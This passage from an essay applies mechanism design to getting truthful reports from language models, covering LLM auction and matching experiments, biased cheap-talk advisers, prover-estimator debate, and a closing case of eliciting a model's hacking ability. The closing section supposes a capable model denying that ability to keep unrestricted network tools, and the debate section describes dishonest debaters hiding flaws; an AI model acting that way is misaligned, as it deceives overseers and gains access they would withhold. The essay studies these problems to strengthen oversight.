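where the others may behave differently on the two sides. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose a bidder values an object at $10 and the clock price is $6. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $10, she either wins at a profit or gets nothing, so staying cannot be worse. At $11, leaving cannot be worse, because staying can no longer earn her anything. She can make both decisions without considering what her rivals might do.

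In the sealed auction, she might bid her true value of $10, lose and get nothing, or bid $11, win at a price of $3 and gain $7. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying. She has to notice that a bid of $10 would also have won at $3 to see that honesty is still optimal. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent can recognise as dominant without this case-by-case reasoning.

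Such an agent also needs to know less about the rules. In an auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission offered television stations falling prices to give up their broadcast rights. To set the offers, it had to check up to 2.7 million possible interference conflicts between stations, and most stations could not have verified those checks. They could still see that their best plan was to accept each offer above the value of staying on air and refuse the first one below it.

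In Li's experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of each auction. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value in the last five rounds.

| Auction | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Plus-X | $3.69 | $1.29 |

A third comparison used cash prizes instead of an auction. Four people either took turns picking from four prizes or submitted ranked lists from which a computer picked for them. They only had to prefer more money to less, yet 36 per cent of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, against 7 per cent of the games with turns.

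### Turning the clock into one report

The simulation argument turns the clock auction into a direct mechanism. The designer asks each bidder for her value and stays in the auction for her until the price reaches it. This is the sealed second-price auction. Honesty is still dominant, because the fourth step of the argument compares the truth with a lie while holding the others' behaviour fixed. But it is no longer obviously dominant, because one report covers every price that the bidder would have met separately. The standard revelation principle preserves outcomes and incentives, but it doesn't guarantee that the incentives stay as easy to see.

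A weaker revelation result holds for obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) proves that a designer can consider only *gradual revelation mechanisms*. Agents take turns, and each choice narrows the set of types that the agent could have. For example, a bidder who stays in at $6 reveals that her value is above $6. An honest agent always chooses the set that contains its true type. An agent reveals its whole type as soon as it can do so without making honesty less obvious.

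Mackenzie's *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* proves a similar result in which agents take turns making public announcements about their private information. In both versions, the designer still has to find the right order and wording of the questions.

Often no such order exists. Bade and Gonczarowski show that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always pick the median of voters' ideal policies. Nor can one auction two objects if the objects must go to those who value them most and losers pay nothing. Suppose a bidder values a bottle of wine at $4, and a violin is for sale afterwards. When the price of the wine reaches $3, staying in is not obviously better than leaving, because she might lose both objects if she stays and might get the violin for nothing if she leaves. The loss from requiring obvious strategy-proofness can be moderate, though. Li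 cites a result that when objects are substitutes and bidders' types are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the highest expected value.

*Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) finds that, without payments, only one mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric between agents. In that mechanism, agents choose one after another in random order, as in Li's game with turns.

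Obvious dominance also doesn't measure how hard a strategy is to find. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, but players often miss it. Using several steps helps most when an agent needs to look only one step ahead, as in a clock auction.

### Confidence in steps

Li's definition also applies to a lone model that reports its confidence. Under the quadratic score, an honest report of 0.7 scores −0.49 if the answer is wrong, while an exaggerated report of 1 scores 0 if the answer is right. Honesty is still optimal, but it is not obviously optimal in Li's sense.

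The developer could instead draw a secret number X between 0 and 1 and offer the model a series of decreasing probabilities. At each probability x, the model chooses between a reward of 1 with probability x and a reward of 1 if its answer is right. Once it chooses the reward that depends on its answer, it can't switch back. If it is still choosing the other option when x reaches X, it gets the reward with probability X.

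Suppose the model believes that its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. While the offer is above 0.7, switching to the answer gives the model a 0.7 chance of the reward, and waiting until the offer falls to 0.7 gives it at least that. Once the offer is below 0.7, waiting can never give it a better chance than switching. Honesty is therefore obviously dominant for a model that compares chances of reward. However, the developer can learn less than from a single report, because the offers may end before the model switches. If X is 0.8, for example, the developer learns only that the model's belief is below 0.8.

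### Language models with one question and with many

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether splitting a decision into steps helps language models as it helps people. In their auctions, three copies of a model each had a value for the item between $0 and $49. They either submitted sealed bids or decided at every 50-cent price increase whether to stay in, without being told when the others left.

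Their second task was matching four students to four schools by *deferred acceptance*. Each student applies to her first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice. Ranking the schools honestly is a dominant strategy for the students. The school priorities in this experiment also allow an obviously strategy-proof version, in which students answer questions such as "Is this your favourite of the remaining schools?" and a student who says yes is matched at once.

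| Model | Average sealed bid minus value | Average clock exit minus value | Pairs of schools in the wrong order (full ranking) | Wrong answers (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 3 of 210 |

The clock brought all four models' bids closer to their true values on average and removed most of the very large errors. These models bid too low in sealed second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too high. The models' most common plan was to bid slightly below their value to keep a profit, which would make sense in a first-price auction.

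The matching results are less clear. An earlier draft from May, *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (2026), reported perfect honesty in the step-by-step version. It measured errors by comparing the order of schools, but a student who is matched after one answer leaves no pair to compare. When Zhu and colleagues counted every answer, Claude was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time. The error rates for rankings and for single answers have different units, so comparing them does not show that steps made matching more truthful.

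Explaining the rules can also help, without changing the format. A prompt with the explanation that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what she pays, reduced the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.95. Laying out what happens after winning and losing reduced it to $1.29. Both effects were statistically significant on their own but narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts tested. In matching, ranking errors fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent with a statement that rejections only redirect a student.

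Such assurances have to be true. According to Li, Google once wrongly claimed that honesty was optimal in its advertising auction, and the American clearing house for medical residents once made the same mistake about its own scheme. Honesty is now almost always best in the residents' scheme, and its organisers advise it, but 17 per cent of applicants in one survey still reported submitting an untruthful ranking.

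Asking for more reasoning often made the models worse. In the May draft, prompting them to plan for a rejection from their first school raised ranking errors from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. Asking what other students expected of them raised errors to 9.1 per cent.

When a model's written plan named an amount, its bid almost always matched. But the plans were little help in explaining why a prompt had worked. Bids improved when the prompt included the sentence about winning and paying, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Telling models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 per cent but did not detectably improve the bids. A developer should therefore judge a format by the reports it produces, not by how well the model explains them.

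These four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to their values, which left little room for a change in format to improve their bids. An independent model classified 45 per cent of the stronger models' plans as explaining why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7 per cent for the main four. One question may therefore be enough for strong models and simple rules, but the results don't show whether this holds for rules that are much harder to understand.

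### Reports that are wrong by a known amount

In all these tasks, honesty is the best strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested advisers in a situation where it is not. They based the test on Crawford and Sobel's "cheap talk" model, in which the adviser gains if the reader overestimates a number between 0 and 1 by a fixed bias.

Suppose the bias is 0.12. If the reader believed every number, the adviser would add 0.12, and if the reader then subtracted 0.12, the adviser would add more. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26, and the reader estimates 0.63 if it is above and 0.13 if it is below. An adviser whose number is exactly 0.26 wants an estimate of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. The reader's average squared error is 0.035.

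In 12,000 messages, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B revealed far more than this. With a bias of 0.12, their reports followed a line of roughly 0.13 plus 0.90 times the true number. A reader who knows the line can infer from a report of 0.58 that the number is 0.50. The reader's average squared error was 0.010, less than a third of the error in equilibrium. With a bias of 0.04, the error was 0.001, compared with 0.013 in equilibrium.

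The result depends on reading the messages correctly. When software compared the messages as text instead of reading the numbers as quantities, the models seemed to reveal almost nothing. The models also differed in how well they understood the game. When asked which estimates the reader and the adviser would prefer, Claude answered correctly in all 15 trials, GPT-4o in 13, Gemini in 10 and Llama in 1. Llama may have just been repeating the number it saw.

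The revelation principle cannot make this arrangement truthful. If the developer asks for the true number, adds 0.12 on the model's behalf and lets the reader subtract it, the reader's estimate equals the model's report, so the model gains by overstating the number. The models' exaggerated reports were useful to the reader only because the models were not responding optimally to the reader's correction.

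This also makes the arrangement fragile. The developer can keep using the correction while the model's weights stay fixed, but training the model on the outcomes of corrected reports gives it an incentive to exaggerate more. According to *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?*, a designer who gives up simple mechanisms loses the ability to predict play. A developer who relies on a predictable error therefore has to measure it again for every version of the model.

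### Debate as an indirect mechanism

A developer can also question models in several steps by having them challenge each other's claims. In an AI safety *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The revelation principle doesn't offer a practical way to replace the debate with direct reports, because the developer would have to produce both models' arguments for them, which takes abilities the judge lacks.

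A dishonest debater can bury a flaw in a part of the argument that is too hard for anyone to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to prevent this:

1. A *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* states a probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks the claim where it thinks the estimate is most wrong.
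4. The two repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

Honesty is advantageous in equilibrium if the argument is *stable*, meaning that it does not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work, adds that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

However, the reward for honesty can be very small. The proof guarantees the honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to the estimates and d is the depth of the debate. If ρ is 10 and d is 3, the guarantee is one ten-thousandth. The theorem requires only a positive reward, but training would have to detect it among much larger random variations in reward.

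In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both roles in debates about long reading passages, with larger models judging. They rewarded the estimator with the quadratic score and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. In the main experiment, which used a one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one.

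Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in equilibrium do not automatically work in training, and that this failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is weak, because the prover was updated only once every five rounds and so had at most 20 updates in the 100 rounds of the main experiment. Its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. The experiment shows that the prover learned nothing from the incentives under these conditions, but not where longer training would have led. Guan and Hou propose making the judge reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both models together, which is sensible whether or not the failure is structural.

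Other evidence on debate is mixed. In tests on code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that adding a critic improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* found "debate hacking" both in debates where models compete and in debates where they seek agreement. A developer should therefore compare a debate with a simpler format on questions with known answers.

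### Choosing a format

The developer should begin by listing everything the model gains or loses from its report. If honesty is not the model's best choice, the first remedy is to change the reward. The choice between one report and several steps then depends on how the model behaves in tests with the same stakes it will face in use.

| What the developer finds | How to ask | What to keep checking |
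|---|---|---|
| Honesty is optimal, and the model is truthful when asked once | One full report | Each new version and any change in stakes |
| Honesty is optimal, but the model makes mistakes or the full report is too long | Several simple questions, or one question with an explanation of why honesty is safe | Every answer, including those that end the procedure |
| Honesty is not optimal, but different types send different reports in a stable pattern | Accept untruthful reports and correct them | The pattern, especially after further training |
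| Different types send the same report | Rely on evidence other than reports | Whether the evidence reveals the model's full ability |

Using several steps is the wrong choice when an early question reveals something the model can exploit, as with the expert who knew the manager's goal. Steps also don't help when the model gains by lying, because the clock works by making an existing reason for honesty easier to see.

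### A model that reports its own hacking ability

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to give a new model unrestricted network tools. Giving them to a model that can break into well-defended networks would cause a loss of 20 units. Withholding them from a model that cannot would cause a loss of 1 unit. The developer should therefore grant the tools only if the chance that the model has the ability is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent.

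The developer starts with a 50 per cent chance that the model is capable and considers simply asking the model whether it is. An incapable model answers no. If a capable model falsely answers no with probability m, a model that answers no has a probability m/(1 + m) of being capable. This is below 4.8 per cent only if m is below about 5 per cent.

Honesty may not be in the model's interest, because it loses the tools if it admits that it has the ability. A large enough reward for admitting this could make honesty worthwhile, but suppose that training is over and the developer has no such reward to offer.

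To estimate m, the developer needs models whose abilities are known. It could train one copy to exploit one kind of planted flaw, leave another copy untrained in that skill, and ask both about it in several wordings. Suppose the capable copy denies the skill in 4 of 200 trials when nothing depends on the answer, and in 70 of 200 when admitting it would mean losing tools. The first estimate of m is 2 per cent, low enough that the developer would grant the tools after a denial. The second is 35 per cent, so a model that denies the skill still has a 26 per cent chance of having it. A developer that tested only without realistic stakes would therefore grant the tools by mistake.

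The developer cannot correct for these denials the way a reader corrects for a constant exaggeration, because a capable model that denies its ability sends the same report as an incapable one. Asking again may not help much either, because a model that has a reason to deny the ability once has the same reason every time. If the denials were independent, three in a row would cut the chance that the model has the ability to about 4 per cent, which is low enough.

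Breaking the question into steps fails for the same reason, so the case belongs in the last row of the table. An admission is still useful because the developer can ask the model to demonstrate the ability. After a denial, the developer should try to bring out the ability by training the model on solved examples and giving it expert tools, and should count refusals as successes. Until the results are in, the developer should apply the restrictions meant for a capable model.

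If the capable copy had never denied its skill under realistic stakes, the developer would have needed about 60 independent trials to be confident that m was below 5 per cent. Even then, the copy might have answered honestly because it recognised the test, or because a newly learned skill was easier to report than an older one.

The developer could also use the answer only to plan further tests. The model would then lose nothing immediately by answering honestly, so a single question might be enough. But if the model predicts that those tests will decide its permissions, it would still have an incentive to deny the ability.
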